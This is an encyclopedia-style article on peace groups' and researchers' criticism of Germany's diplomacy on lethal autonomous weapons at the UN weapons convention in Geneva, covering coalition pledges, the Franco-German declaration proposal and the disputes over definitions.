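# Civil society criticism of Germany's autonomous weapons diplomacy

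## What Germany promised, where the talks take place and who the critics are

Autonomous weapons systems are weapons that, once activated, use sensor data to select and attack targets without further human action. Governments have discussed them at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014 as lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. Germany has taken part from the start, and since 2013 successive German governments have said that they want such weapons outlawed worldwide. Some peace and human rights organisations and some German researchers say that German diplomats worked for less than that. The government has given its side mainly in written answers to members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament.

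### The pledge and its key word

Germany's commitment dates from the coalition agreement that the Christian Democrats (CDU), their Bavarian sister party CSU and the Social Democrats (SPD) concluded in late 2013. Such agreements set out the partners' plans for a parliamentary term. They carry political weight, but no court enforces them. The three parties promised to work towards outlawing under international law ("völkerrechtliche Ächtung") fully automated weapons systems that take the decision to use a weapon away from humans. This promise appears in a passage on military equipment, shortly after a promise to push ahead with a European drone.

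The same parties governed together again from 2018. They moved the pledge to the chapter on disarmament and shortened it. They rejected autonomous weapons systems beyond human control and added: "Wir wollen sie weltweit ächten" ("We want to outlaw them worldwide") (Bundesregierung [federal government], 2018). They also replaced "fully automated" with "autonomous" and dropped the reference to international law. A different coalition reworded the pledge again in 2021.

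Whether any of this promises a treaty depends on the word Ächtung. It comes from the old legal penalty of outlawry, and in modern German it can mean either a legal prohibition or a collective condemnation with no legal force. Reinhard Grünwald and Christoph Kehl observed in *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2020), written for the Bundestag's technology assessment office, that the government's standard formula leaves room for interpretation on this point. In the 2018 agreement, a few lines above the pledge on autonomous weapons, the parties also wanted the use of explosive weapons in densely populated areas "geächtet", and "in all clarity", which sounds more like condemnation than a treaty clause.

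The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, in its *Report on Activities* (2020), assumed the stricter reading, translating "ächten" as "ban" and describing both agreements as committing Germany to work for a new treaty. That goes further than the 2018 wording, but the government's own usage gives it considerable support. The Bundesregierung's *Regulierung von Autonomen Waffensystemen* (2018), a reply to questions from the Greens, said that an international Ächtung did not look achievable for the time being, and that Germany would therefore seek a political declaration "as a first step". This argument only makes sense if Ächtung means more than a declaration. Dahlmann and Dickow (2019), in *Präventive Regulierung autonomer Waffensysteme*, likewise reported that Heiko Maas, then foreign minister, had described a binding ban as the long-term goal. The word is ambiguous, but government officials using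 it in 2018 seem to have meant an eventual legal ban.

### The Geneva talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 to restrict or prohibit weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The convention is a framework to which member states (125 in 2019) add protocols on particular weapons. The five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. Dahlmann and Dickow point out that most of these only limit how armies may use a weapon. The 1995 laser protocol is the only case in which CCW states prohibited the use of a weapon preventively, and campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite it as their model.

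In November 2013 the member states agreed to start talks on autonomous weapons the following year. The German defence blog Augen geradeaus!, in *Anlauf für Verbot ‚von ‚Killer-Robotern‘ in der UN-Waffenkonvention* (2013), joked that the United Nations had promptly followed the draft coalition agreement, and described the purpose as adding such systems to the list of outlawed weapons. The states had agreed to much less than that. They held three informal expert meetings, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met since 2017. At the outset the group had no mandate to negotiate. It could clarify technical and legal questions and recommend a next step, and the member states would then have to decide whether to negotiate a protocol.

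The states in the talks decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The rule also shapes texts well before a decision is due. Marius Pletsch, who attended the August 2019 session as a campaigner, described two examples in a 2019 article for the Informationsstelle Militarisierung, an anti-militarist research association in Tübingen. The US delegation made clear that it would not support a report that referred explicitly to human control over weapons, and the references were removed. Russia wanted as few meeting days as possible over the next two years and proposed 20, while most delegations preferred 30. The draft went forward with the number still in square brackets.

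States have got around the CCW's consensus rule before by negotiating elsewhere. Talks on anti-personnel mines and on cluster munitions both began in the CCW and stalled there, so willing governments concluded treaties among themselves. Pletsch counts Germany, with Canada and Belgium, among the states that led the way on mines. That precedent makes German caution on autonomous weapons harder for campaigners to accept. But a treaty made outside the CCW has no direct effect on states that don't join it. According to Dahlmann and Dickow, 28 states had called for a ban on LAWS by the beginning of 2019, while the United States, Russia, Israel and South Korea opposed one. Those four are among the countries with the means to build such weapons and an interest in doing so. Their opposition helps explain the lack of a treaty, because under the consensus rule Germany could not have got a ban through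 the CCW even by demanding one at every session.

Germany had more influence over the process than most countries. It chaired the informal talks in 2015 and 2016, and the German government told the Greens that the 2014 meeting had been largely a German initiative and that chairing the talks had let it help define the terms of the discussion. Grünwald and Kehl, in their report for the Bundestag, agree that Germany was a driving force and find its search for consensus understandable in a body that needs unanimity. But they add that Germany, as a mediator, refrained from pressing its own position more assertively, which is a milder version of the campaigners' criticism.

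### Campaigners and policy researchers

Most of the criticism comes from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations founded in 2013 that wants a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch, a New York-based organisation that documents abuses worldwide, coordinated the Campaign for many years, with Mary Wareham as global coordinator. The German coordinator was Facing Finance, a Berlin group that otherwise presses banks and investors to stop funding arms makers and companies that violate human rights. Thomas Küchenmeister, the director of Facing Finance, has been the Campaign's main German spokesman.

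In March 2019 the coalition held its first global meeting since 2014. It chose Berlin partly because it saw a chance to persuade the German government to take a leading role. Nearly 100 campaigners came. They took a robot to the Brandenburg Gate, and Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines, told reporters that Germany could not "lead from the rear". Calls for a ban also came from outside the peace movement. Wareham and Küchenmeister met the federation of German industry (BDI), whose members include arms manufacturers and which, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, had urged the government to work for a treaty. They also met the German Informatics Society, which had 20,000 members and had asked the government for more ambition.

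Several of the Campaign's member organisations matter for the German dispute. The Deutsche Friedensgesellschaft – Vereinigte KriegsdienstgegnerInnen (DFG-VK), one of the country's oldest and largest peace societies, joined after the Berlin meeting and sent Pletsch to Geneva that August. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) follows UN disarmament meetings through its programme Reaching Critical Will and publishes accounts of what delegations say there, so it is a useful source on the talks as well as a critic. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) is an association of researchers whose German members include Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, and Jürgen Altmann, a physicist in Dortmund. Both took part in the Berlin meeting. Their academic work is also used outside the Campaign, and Grünwald and Kehl cite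 Altmann in their report to parliament.

All these groups want a treaty and judge German conduct against that aim. Anja Dahlmann, who wrote her 2019 study with Marcel Dickow at the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (SWP), is in a different position. The SWP is a Berlin institute that advises the government and the Bundestag on foreign policy. It also led the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), an expert panel that Dahlmann worked with and the German government funded. In its 2018 reply, the government listed this funding among its contributions to the cause and noted that iPRAW had presented its findings on the margins of the Geneva sessions.

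The panel's government funding is a reason to read its friendlier judgements with some care, though Dahlmann and Dickow still found fault with the government. They complained that Germany had no working definition of LAWS and that the defence ministry's 2016 White Paper did not mention military robotics, and they said the government should spell out what it understood by human control. They supported the goal of Ächtung, but thought a binding protocol unlikely given the course of the talks and expected a compromise such as a political declaration. They mostly criticised poor preparation. The campaigners made the harsher complaint that Germany lacked the will, which needs different evidence.

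### What a written answer to parliament can show

Much of the government's side of the argument is recorded in its replies to written parliamentary questions. Under the Bundestag's rules of procedure, a parliamentary group or five per cent of the members can send the government a list of written questions, called a Kleine Anfrage ("small inquiry"). The government is supposed to answer within fourteen days, though it often asks for more time. The Bundestag publishes the questions and answers together as a numbered document, and no debate or vote follows. Opposition parties use these inquiries most, since they oblige ministries to commit to positions in writing.

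The ministry responsible for a subject answers parliamentary questions on behalf of the whole government. The Foreign Office is responsible for the Geneva talks, so it sent the reply of 2 July 2018 "on behalf of the federal government", including the answers about the armed forces' weapons and the defence ministry's research. Katja Keul, Agnieszka Brugger, Tobias Lindner and other Greens, then in opposition, had submitted the questions. They introduced them with a summary of the Campaign's demands, so the exchange was partly between campaigners and diplomats, with members of parliament as intermediaries. Keul went to Geneva for the talks in August 2019 and was, according to the Campaign, the first member of any parliament to take part.

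A government reply to a parliamentary question is good evidence of what the government was prepared to say officially on a given date. It records definitions, proposals and spending, and because the Federal Constitutional Court recognises a duty to answer parliament, a false statement would be a serious matter. It is much weaker evidence of what diplomats did. The court allows the government to withhold information, for instance where disclosure would harm the interests of the state, and officials can say little without invoking any exception. When the Greens asked which countries besides France Germany had coordinated its position with, officials answered that it had done so with all the states that mattered for the positions of the various groups. When the Greens asked whether the government would work for a mandate to negotiate a ban convention from 2019, officials referred them to an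 earlier answer about reactions to a Franco-German working paper. That answer does not mention such a convention.

The German government also said in its preliminary remarks that its answers concerned only conceivable future weapons that would leave humans no part in decisions over life and death. Every assurance that follows, including the one that Germany neither conducts nor plans research projects on LAWS, applies only to those weapons. Readers who share the campaigners' broader idea of an autonomous weapon will think the government promised far more than it did.

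### Three charges

Critics accuse Germany of three things, often together. One is that it sought a weaker instrument than it had promised, a political declaration that is not legally binding instead of the Ächtung the coalition parties had spoken of. Another is that it defined LAWS so strictly that a ban would cover hardly any weapon anyone is likely to build. The most serious is that it blocked, or at least slowed down, states that wanted to go further.

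Pletsch makes all of these charges in his article for the Informationsstelle Militarisierung, though he is more careful about obstruction than the general tone suggests. He blames the deadlock chiefly on the United States and Russia, and accuses Germany of slowing the talks in Geneva while its foreign minister posed in public as a leader of the movement. The charges are separate, because a government can press for a binding treaty that covers almost nothing, or a declaration that covers a great deal, without obstructing anyone. Working papers and published definitions largely show which instrument Germany wanted and which weapons it had in mind. To show that it blocked others, a critic has to know what German delegates did when other states asked for more.

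## The Franco-German proposal for a non-binding declaration, 2017 to 2019

When the Group of Governmental Experts first met, in November 2017, France and Germany submitted a joint working paper, CCW/GGE.1/2017/WP.4, proposing that the CCW states issue a non-binding political declaration. Germany's coalition parties had promised to outlaw autonomous weapons, and over the next two years German campaigners argued that a declaration would not fulfil that promise.

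### What France and Germany proposed

In July 2018, the German government summarised the paper for the Greens as a series of steps. The CCW states would first issue a declaration laying down the principle of effective human control over all future LAWS. They would then agree on transparency measures and set up a scientific advisory body within the CCW, where governments could exchange information about new technology. A military code of conduct would come later. Officials called the declaration a first step towards Ächtung (outlawing the weapons), but the last step they listed, the code of conduct, would not be a treaty either.

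The proposed declaration was vague about human control. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), it would leave the final decision on lethal force to people, who would also keep "sufficient control" over their weapons. Governments with very different ideas of what is sufficient could have signed it. Dahlmann and Dickow's complaint that Germany had not spelled out what it meant by human control applies here too.

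The German government told the Greens that the other states had received the paper "with interest". In *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, Ray Acheson (2017) of Reaching Critical Will reported a wider range of reactions at the November 2017 session. Japan called the paper "persuasive and valuable". Switzerland supported a declaration in principle, as an achievable next step that could give the talks momentum and commit states to a certain level of human control. Brazil wanted a binding instrument but did not rule out a declaration if it helped to settle a definition. Cuba had concerns and asked that the session's report show the lack of consensus on the idea. Algeria could accept voluntary measures only after a legal protocol, the reverse of the order France and Germany proposed.

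The United States said that it did not support a declaration at that time. This was a problem for the German strategy, which relied on the major military powers being more likely to accept a declaration than a treaty. Under the consensus rule, a declaration needed American agreement just as much as a protocol did, and in 2017 the United States wanted neither. The strategy still had some chance, because it is easier to persuade a government to drop its objections to a non-binding text than to a binding one, but it was unlikely to succeed.

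### The government's reasons

In the July 2018 reply, officials conceded that the Geneva talks had not made the concrete progress towards an Ächtung that the government wanted. They said the CCW states were too far apart to achieve one, but the working paper could bridge their differences and keep entrenched positions from stalling the talks. At the next session, in August 2018, Germany would therefore seek a mandate to negotiate the declaration.

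So the government was prepared to ask for a negotiating mandate. In question 25, the Greens asked whether it would seek one for a ban convention. Officials sidestepped the question by pointing to answer 6, which covers only the friendly reception of the working paper and the decision, due in November 2018, on extending the expert group's work into 2019. Since officials had just described the mandate they did want, the government most likely did not intend to seek one for a ban.

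In Answer 6, officials also wrote that the Franco-German options were the only concrete suggestions so far for the group's further work. Many states of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large grouping of mostly developing countries, had already called for a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations, though officials could fairly have called this a demand rather than a programme of work. The claim was out of date within weeks, when Austria, Brazil and Chile formally proposed negotiating a treaty to guarantee meaningful human control. *Crunch Time* (2019), by PAX, a Dutch peace organisation and member of the Campaign, noted that there were now two concrete proposals.

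The government's answer on national law is harder to defend. The Greens asked whether Germany would outlaw autonomous weapons at home, whatever happened in Geneva. Officials replied that international humanitarian law (the law that governs the conduct of war) and arms control agreements already bound Germany, so the government planned no further legislation. But the coalition parties would not have needed to promise a ban if those rules already contained one. Russia and the United States also had no veto over a German statute. Germany said it had no research projects on LAWS, so a national ban would have required it to give up little.

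### Objections to the declaration

By March 2018, the Campaign was complaining that Germany had gone along with France's reluctance to accept binding rules. The think tank European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) took a similar view in *Débat en Allemagne et en Europe sur les « robots tueurs »*, an article published just after the August 2018 session. The article presents Germany's position as an attempt to please everyone: a public uneasy about military matters, businesses that wanted to lead in artificial intelligence, and a French partner unwilling to back a full ban.

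Sauer, who had attended the session for ICRAC, gave ECFR a more careful objection. He thought the declaration "a good first step" but worried that some countries would support it so that the talks would end there. A government could answer this by saying publicly what should come after the declaration and by when. German officials named later steps, but none of them was a treaty and they gave no dates.

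Maas raised expectations in September 2018, when he asked the UN General Assembly to support his initiative to ban fully autonomous weapons "before it is too late". Campaigners timed their demands to an arms control conference he was due to host in Berlin the following March. On 10 March 2019, Facing Finance (2019) and eleven other German organisations, including Greenpeace, Oxfam and the church aid agencies Brot für die Welt and Misereor, wrote to him. They welcomed the coalition pledges of 2013 and 2018 and an announcement by the German military's cyber command that it would not acquire autonomous weapons, but wrote that Germany was significantly contradicting the coalition agreement by proposing a mere declaration of intent.

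To support their claim of a contradiction, the twelve groups quoted the promise of a "völkerrechtliche Ächtung", a phrase that appears in the 2013 agreement but not in the 2018 one. The contradiction is therefore less plain than they made it look, although Maas's own appeal at the UN supports their case. They also made a tactical argument that a declaration would probably not help draw the United States, Russia or Israel into efforts for an Ächtung, which was a reasonable guess after the American response in 2017. They asked Maas to announce a change of course at his conference, to demand treaty negotiations in Geneva, and to adopt a national moratorium on autonomous weapons until a treaty was in place.

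Maas did not take up the request for treaty negotiations. At the conference on 15 March, he told around 450 experts, politicians and diplomats that he wanted to "codify the principle of human control over all deadly weapons systems internationally" and so take a big step towards a global ban. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, whose coordinator Wareham attended, noted that he never explicitly proposed negotiating a treaty. A listener could have taken his words for such a proposal, because codifying a principle usually means writing it into law. According to press reports from that month, he was still pushing the non-binding declaration.

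When the Campaign met in Berlin the following week, the German broadcaster DW reported that the government favoured a ban in essence but preferred the declaration for tactical reasons, because it kept countries such as the United States in the conversation. Küchenmeister replied that a declaration was not enough to establish a ban and that Germany should join the 28 states calling for one. Williams said that anyone waiting for the United States to support a ban would wait forever. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and co-founder of the Campaign, went further and said that non-binding declarations gave the opponents of a ban "perfect cover". That may describe a later danger, but it fits poorly with 2017, because the United States turned down the declaration, which a government looking for cover would have welcomed.

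The BDI and the German Informatics Society also wanted a legally binding ban. The BDI's support is striking because its members include arms makers, but they may have had little to lose from a ban. In May 2019 Armin Pappberger, the chief executive of one such member, Rheinmetall, told shareholders that the company did not develop, make or sell autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. The computer scientists' support perhaps carries more weight, since they had no arms business to protect.

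### The Greens' motion

In June 2019 the Greens turned the campaigners' demands into a motion for the Bundestag. Keul, Brugger and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Für einen VN-Verbotsvertrag* that aiming for a declaration misjudged how urgently binding rules were needed and contradicted the government's own public statements. They argued that some countries were using the slow talks to catch up technologically, and that the more states invested in military artificial intelligence, the harder it would be to reverse the trend.

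They asked the Bundestag to call on the government to do five things:

- declare itself expressly for a ban on LAWS;
- press within the CCW for negotiations on a binding ban treaty;
- impose a national moratorium on developing and acquiring such weapons until international rules existed, as the UN expert Christof Heyns had proposed in 2013;
- persuade other EU states to do the same;
- work for a common position of the EU governments in favour of a comprehensive ban.

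A Bundestag resolution of this kind puts political pressure on a government but does not legally bind it. The moratorium was probably the most useful of the five demands, because Germany could have acted on it alone. The demand for treaty talks had the same weakness as the letter to Maas, since both asked Germany to press its case in Geneva, where Russia and the United States could refuse.

### Would a treaty without the major powers have worked?

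Human Rights Watch (2019) answered that refusal the day before Maas's conference, pointing out that Germany had negotiated and signed the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, both made outside the CCW. Wareham said those treaties had been "enormously effective without the signature of some major powers". On this view, the stigma a treaty attaches to a weapon also affects governments that never sign. Human Rights Watch concluded that states needed to find a new avenue for addressing autonomous weapons soon, before anyone fielded them.

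The German government and Human Rights Watch disagreed mainly about whether an agreement had to include, from the start, the countries most likely to build the weapons. Germany wanted them included and accepted a weaker text to get them to join. Human Rights Watch wanted a strong text first and expected it to influence countries outside the agreement over time. If the critics are right that a treaty would stigmatize the weapons even among countries that did not join, Germany gave up a lot by continuing to negotiate within the CCW. Willing states could have made a treaty without American or Russian consent, and German support would have helped them a great deal.

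The precedent may not carry over to autonomous weapons. Mines and cluster munitions had maimed civilians for decades before governments banned them, and campaigners could show the victims. In 2019 campaigners were arguing largely about weapons that did not yet exist. Autonomous weapons are also harder to recognise than mines, because a drone that needs an operator's approval to fire can look identical to one that doesn't and differ only in software. And an army that gives up mines loses a useful but replaceable weapon, while many governments thought autonomy might decide future wars.

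Human Rights Watch also cited the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which states negotiated through the UN General Assembly. That example supports the government's position more than its critics', because neither Germany nor any nuclear-armed state has joined. The landmine treaty has also come under strain. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave it because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined. These cases suggest that the government had real reasons for wanting to include the major powers, though they do not show that a treaty among willing states would have failed.

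The wish to include the United States and Russia still has to be judged by its results. If their participation required a weaker text, that text should at least have included the principle of human control that Germany set out to secure.

### The Alliance declaration and the eleven guiding principles

Germany got a declaration of sorts on 26 September 2019, when dozens of foreign ministers endorsed a short text on LAWS at a meeting of the Alliance for Multilateralism in New York during the UN General Assembly. France and Germany had brought this group of governments together to defend international cooperation. The Alliance called on states to help develop "an effective and comprehensive normative and operational framework" for these weapons within the CCW. It also encouraged them to apply the attached eleven guiding principles, on which the Group of Governmental Experts had already agreed.

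The campaigners used milder language than they had in March. The Campaign's press release *Only a new ban treaty will prevent a future of killer robots* (2019) saw in the initiative a desire for progress at the highest level of government and asked ministers to use it to open treaty negotiations. Wareham called it another step on the path to an inevitable treaty. But Human Rights Watch's *‘Killer Robots:’ Ban Treaty Is the Only Credible Solution* (2019) also described the declaration as unambitious and ambiguous. Some governments used "normative framework" to mean guidelines that would leave existing law unchanged, while others meant a new treaty. This ambiguity helps explain why so many ministers could endorse the text.

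In November the CCW states formally adopted the eleven principles. Among them are these:

- international humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons systems, including LAWS;
- humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines";
- interaction between humans and machines should ensure that weapons are used lawfully, and its extent should depend on factors such as the operational context;
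- states must ensure accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command and control;
- states should consider how the new technology might help them to comply with the law;
- the CCW is an appropriate framework for the subject.

In the German Federal Foreign Office's *Foreign Minister Maas on agreement of guiding principles* (2019), Maas welcomed a broad consensus on "red lines" and a big step towards a worldwide ban, but added that Germany was far from having reached its objective. His ministry called the guiding principles the first politically binding rules on LAWS and said they contained many proposals from a draft declaration that France and Germany had put forward in 2018.

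Both descriptions are generous, because none of the eleven principles prohibits a weapon and the states adopted them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", as guidance for further talks. Richard Moyes examined the text line by line in Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019). Article 36 is a British organisation that belongs to the Campaign, and Moyes was a hostile reader, but his main points are easy to check. He wrote that the principle on humanitarian law adds nothing, because no state in the talks had ever argued that the law did not apply. He found the principle on human-machine interaction useful, but only as a placeholder for more substantial work. The principle on technology helping states to comply with the law came mainly from the United States, and Moyes thought it subtly protected weapons from criticism.

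He also noticed that the 2019 list was the previous year's list with one paragraph added. France and Germany could say they had delivered the political declaration they had promised by attaching the list to the Alliance text, although the content had not changed.

The gap between the principles and the 2017 working paper is more revealing. France and Germany had set out to establish effective human control over LAWS. The eleven principles mention human responsibility, human-machine interaction and a chain of human command and control, but they do not require a person to control target selection or the decision to attack. A commander who sends out a fully autonomous weapon under proper orders could satisfy the chain-of-command principle. Responsibility for the omission seems to lie mostly with other states. According to Pletsch's account of the August 2019 session, the American delegation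 would not accept a report with explicit references to human control.

The United States and Russia accepted the principles along with everyone else, so Germany's method did bring the major powers into an agreement. But in August 2019 both countries again opposed treaty negotiations, calling them "premature".

### Whether Germany blocked a treaty

By the end of 2019, critics were indisputably right that Germany had sought an instrument weaker than a ban, and the government had never denied it. Officials disagreed with them only about whether the declaration would lead to a ban or take its place.

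The campaigners' own reports provide little evidence that Germany itself blocked treaty negotiations. After the April 2018 session, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) named five states that had explicitly rejected any move to negotiate new law: France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Human Rights Watch named Russia, Israel, South Korea and the United States as the states that refused to support treaty negotiations in November 2018, and in September 2019 it mainly blamed Russia and the United States for the lack of progress. None of these lists includes Germany, but the first includes its partner France, which gives some support to the complaint that Germany had tied itself to a government opposed to binding rules.

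Acheson reported that France and Germany, while presenting their proposal at the first session in 2017, repeated their belief that a prohibition was premature. Eight months later, the German government gave parliament a different explanation, that a ban was not achievable because other states disagreed. By calling a ban premature, Germany had added to that opposition. Most states in the room favoured a binding instrument, so the remark can only have helped the minority. Still, Acheson listed the opponents of a ban at that session as Israel, Russia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States, and did not include Germany. The twelve organisations that wrote to Maas in March 2019 did not accuse him of obstruction either. They complained that most CCW states wanted to start negotiations and that Germany had so far failed to support them.

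## The dispute over which weapons Germany wants banned, 2018 to 2024

Critics say that under Germany's definition of LAWS, even a binding treaty would achieve little because it would prohibit only weapons that hardly anyone would build.

### The definition of 2018

A preliminary remark limited the German government's July 2018 answers to weapons "gänzlich" (wholly) outside human decisions over life and death. In the same remark, the government added that it understood the term used in Geneva not to cover weapons with autonomous sub-functions, such as munitions disposal systems, mine-clearing systems and "military protection systems".

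An exception for protection systems is much bigger than one for mine-clearing robots, which hardly anyone wants to outlaw. Protection systems can include air defences that detect an incoming missile and fire at it faster than a person could react. In *Internationale Ächtung autonomer Waffensysteme* (2022), Al-Dailami, Hunko and Nastić, three Bundestag members from the left-wing opposition party Die Linke, cited the American-made Patriot system as an example. They described Patriot, which the Bundeswehr uses, as highly autonomous in detecting and shooting down missiles.

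In question 18, the Greens asked for a list of the Bundeswehr's autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Officials answered that it had none. They said its weapons were either remote-controlled or "automated", meaning that they followed pre-programmed algorithms and so did not decide over life and death by themselves. This distinction is weak because an autonomous weapon's software also follows algorithms that somebody wrote or trained. The government explained how it classifies weapons, but not how much any German weapon can do without a person.

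Question 19 was whether the government had guidelines on how much autonomy it would accept in the weapons it bought. Officials named none. They wrote that humans must keep the power to decide over life and death, and that the government therefore rejected weapons that take the decision to use force against persons away from humans. Without the preliminary remark, this would be a fairly broad rejection, since it lacks the word "wholly" and seems to cover a drone that picks out soldiers to kill after someone launches it. Because of the remark, though, the government could say that it had meant only weapons entirely beyond human control.

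### Two words in the 2021 coalition agreement

In November 2021, the Social Democrats (SPD), the Greens and the liberal Free Democrats (FDP) agreed to govern together. They rejected only "lethal" autonomous weapons that were "completely" ("vollständig") beyond human control, whereas the 2018 coalition had rejected autonomous weapons beyond human control without either qualifier. The new partners also promised to push actively for the international Ächtung of the weapons they rejected.

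The German section of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reacted within days. Küchenmeister, Brakel and Pletsch (2021) wrote in *New German “Traffic Light Coalition” Ambivalent About Legally Binding Action* that the section was "deeply disappointed", and complained that the text avoided the terms "meaningful human control" and "legally-binding". They recalled that during the election campaign Kevin Kühnert, a deputy chairman of the SPD, had pledged to support a ban binding under international law, and that Katja Keul had made the same commitment for the Greens. The Green manifesto had promised binding international rules on autonomy in weapons and a binding ban on uses that violate ethical principles or international law.

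The campaigners had a good case that the parties had broken their pledges, since nothing in the agreement explicitly commits them to a binding ban. But they made the retreat look larger than it was by translating "Ächtung" as "rejection", when a year earlier the Campaign had translated the related verb as "ban". The new pledge was as ambiguous about the legal instrument as its predecessor, but it described different weapons.

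Even that change was smaller than it looked, because "completely" means much the same as the "wholly" that officials had used in July 2018. The coalition partners had brought their pledge into line with the definition that German diplomats already used. The word "lethal" can be explained by the official name of the subject in Geneva, lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The Greens, who had questioned the government's policy from opposition, now shared responsibility for it. In December 2021 Keul and Tobias Lindner, who had signed the 2018 questions with her, became ministers of state in the Foreign Office, a post below the foreign minister.

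### Die Linke's questions

In August 2022 Al-Dailami and colleagues asked the new government why the coalition had added the two words (question 2). They also asked what "completely" beyond human control meant, and how people could keep control when software filtered information about possible targets and passed it on automatically (question 3). The latter question points to a gap in any definition based on autonomy, because a person can approve every attack and still decide very little if the software has chosen the targets and there is no time to check its choices.

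Question 8 was why Germany insisted on separating lethal from non-lethal weapons. Çetin and Menninger (2024), in *Feministische Außenpolitik in der Praxis*, written for the peace society DFG-VK and the German section of WILPF, explain why campaigners dislike the word "lethal". They worry more about the lack of human control than about how deadly the weapon is, and some autonomous systems carry less-lethal weapons or operate where nobody intends to kill. Police forces and border guards are the obvious users of such systems. A treaty limited to lethal weapons might leave these systems out, although the CCW covers the conduct of war and would probably have reached them only indirectly anyway.

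The government replied in Bundestag document 20/3631. According to *Zur internationalen Ächtung autonomer Waffensysteme*, a later inquiry by Al-Dailami, Nastić and colleagues, officials declined to comment on the coalition agreement's passages about autonomous weapons because the agreement was not an official government document. This is formally correct, since coalition agreements are concluded by parties, but it is a poor reason for not addressing the word "completely". The government had used that word itself in June 2022, two months before Die Linke's inquiry, when it answered another member's written question about its efforts towards an Ächtung.

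In the preliminary remark to the 2022 reply, officials used different wording, writing that fully autonomous weapons "unterliegen keinem Rahmen menschlicher Kontrolle" (are subject to no framework of human control). This is, if anything, narrower than the coalition's wording, since an order, a map and a time limit could be enough to count as a "framework".

### The text of the 23 states

Die Linke's question 6 was about a joint text that Switzerland introduced in Geneva on 11 March 2022 on behalf of 23 states. The states committed themselves to work together to prohibit autonomous weapons that are "not sufficiently predictable or controllable to meet legal requirements". They wanted agreed limits on other autonomous weapons, for example on the type of target and the duration, area and scale of use. Operators would also have to be able to intervene in time and switch the weapon off. Voluntary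 measures could complement international rules but not replace them.

Germany was not among the 23. Al-Dailami and colleagues wrote that it had refused to sign, but the Swiss statement only lists the sponsors, with an open invitation for others to join at any time. A state missing from the list may have refused, or may have preferred to work on its own text. Germany's alliances did not prevent it from joining, since the sponsors included Belgium and Luxembourg, which belong to both NATO and the EU, and the EU members Austria, Ireland and Malta.

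The difference in substance may explain more. "Not sufficiently controllable" is a wider category than "completely beyond human control". The 23 states' ban would cover a weapon that its operator can influence a little, but not enough to keep its use lawful, while the German ban would not.

### Whether an off switch counts as control

By April 2024 Al-Dailami and several colleagues had left Die Linke for the BSW, a new party around Sahra Wagenknecht. In their first question, about the government's 2022 formula, they asked how it defined the absence of any framework of human control, whether such weapons already existed, and at what technical point a weapon with autonomous functions became LAWS. They also asked whether a lethal weapon counted as LAWS if the human could only start its mission and abort it with a "kill switch".

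The case was well chosen because either answer would have been awkward. If being able to start and stop a weapon is enough control, almost every weapon falls outside the ban, since somebody launches it. If it is not enough, the ban covers weapons that armies already use, including some loitering munitions (drones that wait over an area and destroy themselves by striking a target). Al-Dailami and colleagues thought the government's formula raised a philosophical question when a technical one was needed, and that it harmed the cause of an Ächtung (outlawing) of these weapons.

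The government replied in document 20/11452. Two years later, the Bundesregierung's *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026) still referred members to four of the answers in that reply, though not to the one on the kill switch. The same document distinguishes automated weapons, autonomous weapons under human control and fully autonomous weapons outside human control, but gives no technical test for telling them apart.

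The government's classification of a real weapon is a better guide to its thinking. The Bundesregierung's *Zum möglichen Einsatz von KI-Drohnen aus deutscher Ko-Produktion in der Ukraine* (2025) is a reply to the far-right AfD about drones that the German company Helsing had developed with a Ukrainian partner. According to press reports the AfD cited, the drone compares its camera images with stored data on tanks, guns and command posts, and dives on a match without further orders. Asked whether the drones were LAWS, the government said that states had not agreed on a definition, but that in its view the drones were not completely beyond human control.

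The AfD had also asked whether anyone could call off an attack once it had begun, and whether a person or the software would do so. Officials refused to say because the answer would touch on Ukraine's military capabilities. Wartime secrecy is a respectable reason, but it means the public has to take the weapon's classification on trust, without knowing the one fact that the BSW had thought might decide it.

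### The case for a narrow ban

The critics are probably right that few armies would want a weapon entirely beyond human control, but a ban limited to such weapons can still have value. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers prohibits only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness and still allows laser range-finders. States could agree on it partly because they gave up so little.

The government also has a better defence, which is that it proposed regulation as well as a ban. From 2022 Germany supported a two-tier approach, which the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI defines as prohibiting certain autonomous weapons and placing specific limits and requirements on the development and use of all others. SIPRI reports that most states in the 2022 talks could accept this as one possible way to proceed, while a handful opposed it.

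Campaigners wanted two tiers as well. In April 2022, Acheson (2022), in *Intersessional meeting on autonomous weapons highlights two paths forward*, reported that France and Germany had called for a ban on "fully" autonomous weapons and regulation of "partially" autonomous ones, while Stop Killer Robots drew the line elsewhere. Germany, France and five other European states put their idea into a working paper that July, which Dahlmann (2023), in *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle*, summarised for a Bundestag subcommittee. Austria's version appears in a document from the Austrian parliament, Parlament Österreich. The proposals compare as follows:

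| Proposal | Weapons to prohibit | Rules for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| France, Germany and five other European states | Fully autonomous weapons | Regulation to secure human control over the use of force |
| The 23 states | Weapons not predictable or controllable enough to meet legal requirements | Limits on targets, duration, area and scale; timely intervention and deactivation |
| Austria | Certain weapons, on legal or ethical grounds | Legal regulation to secure meaningful human control |
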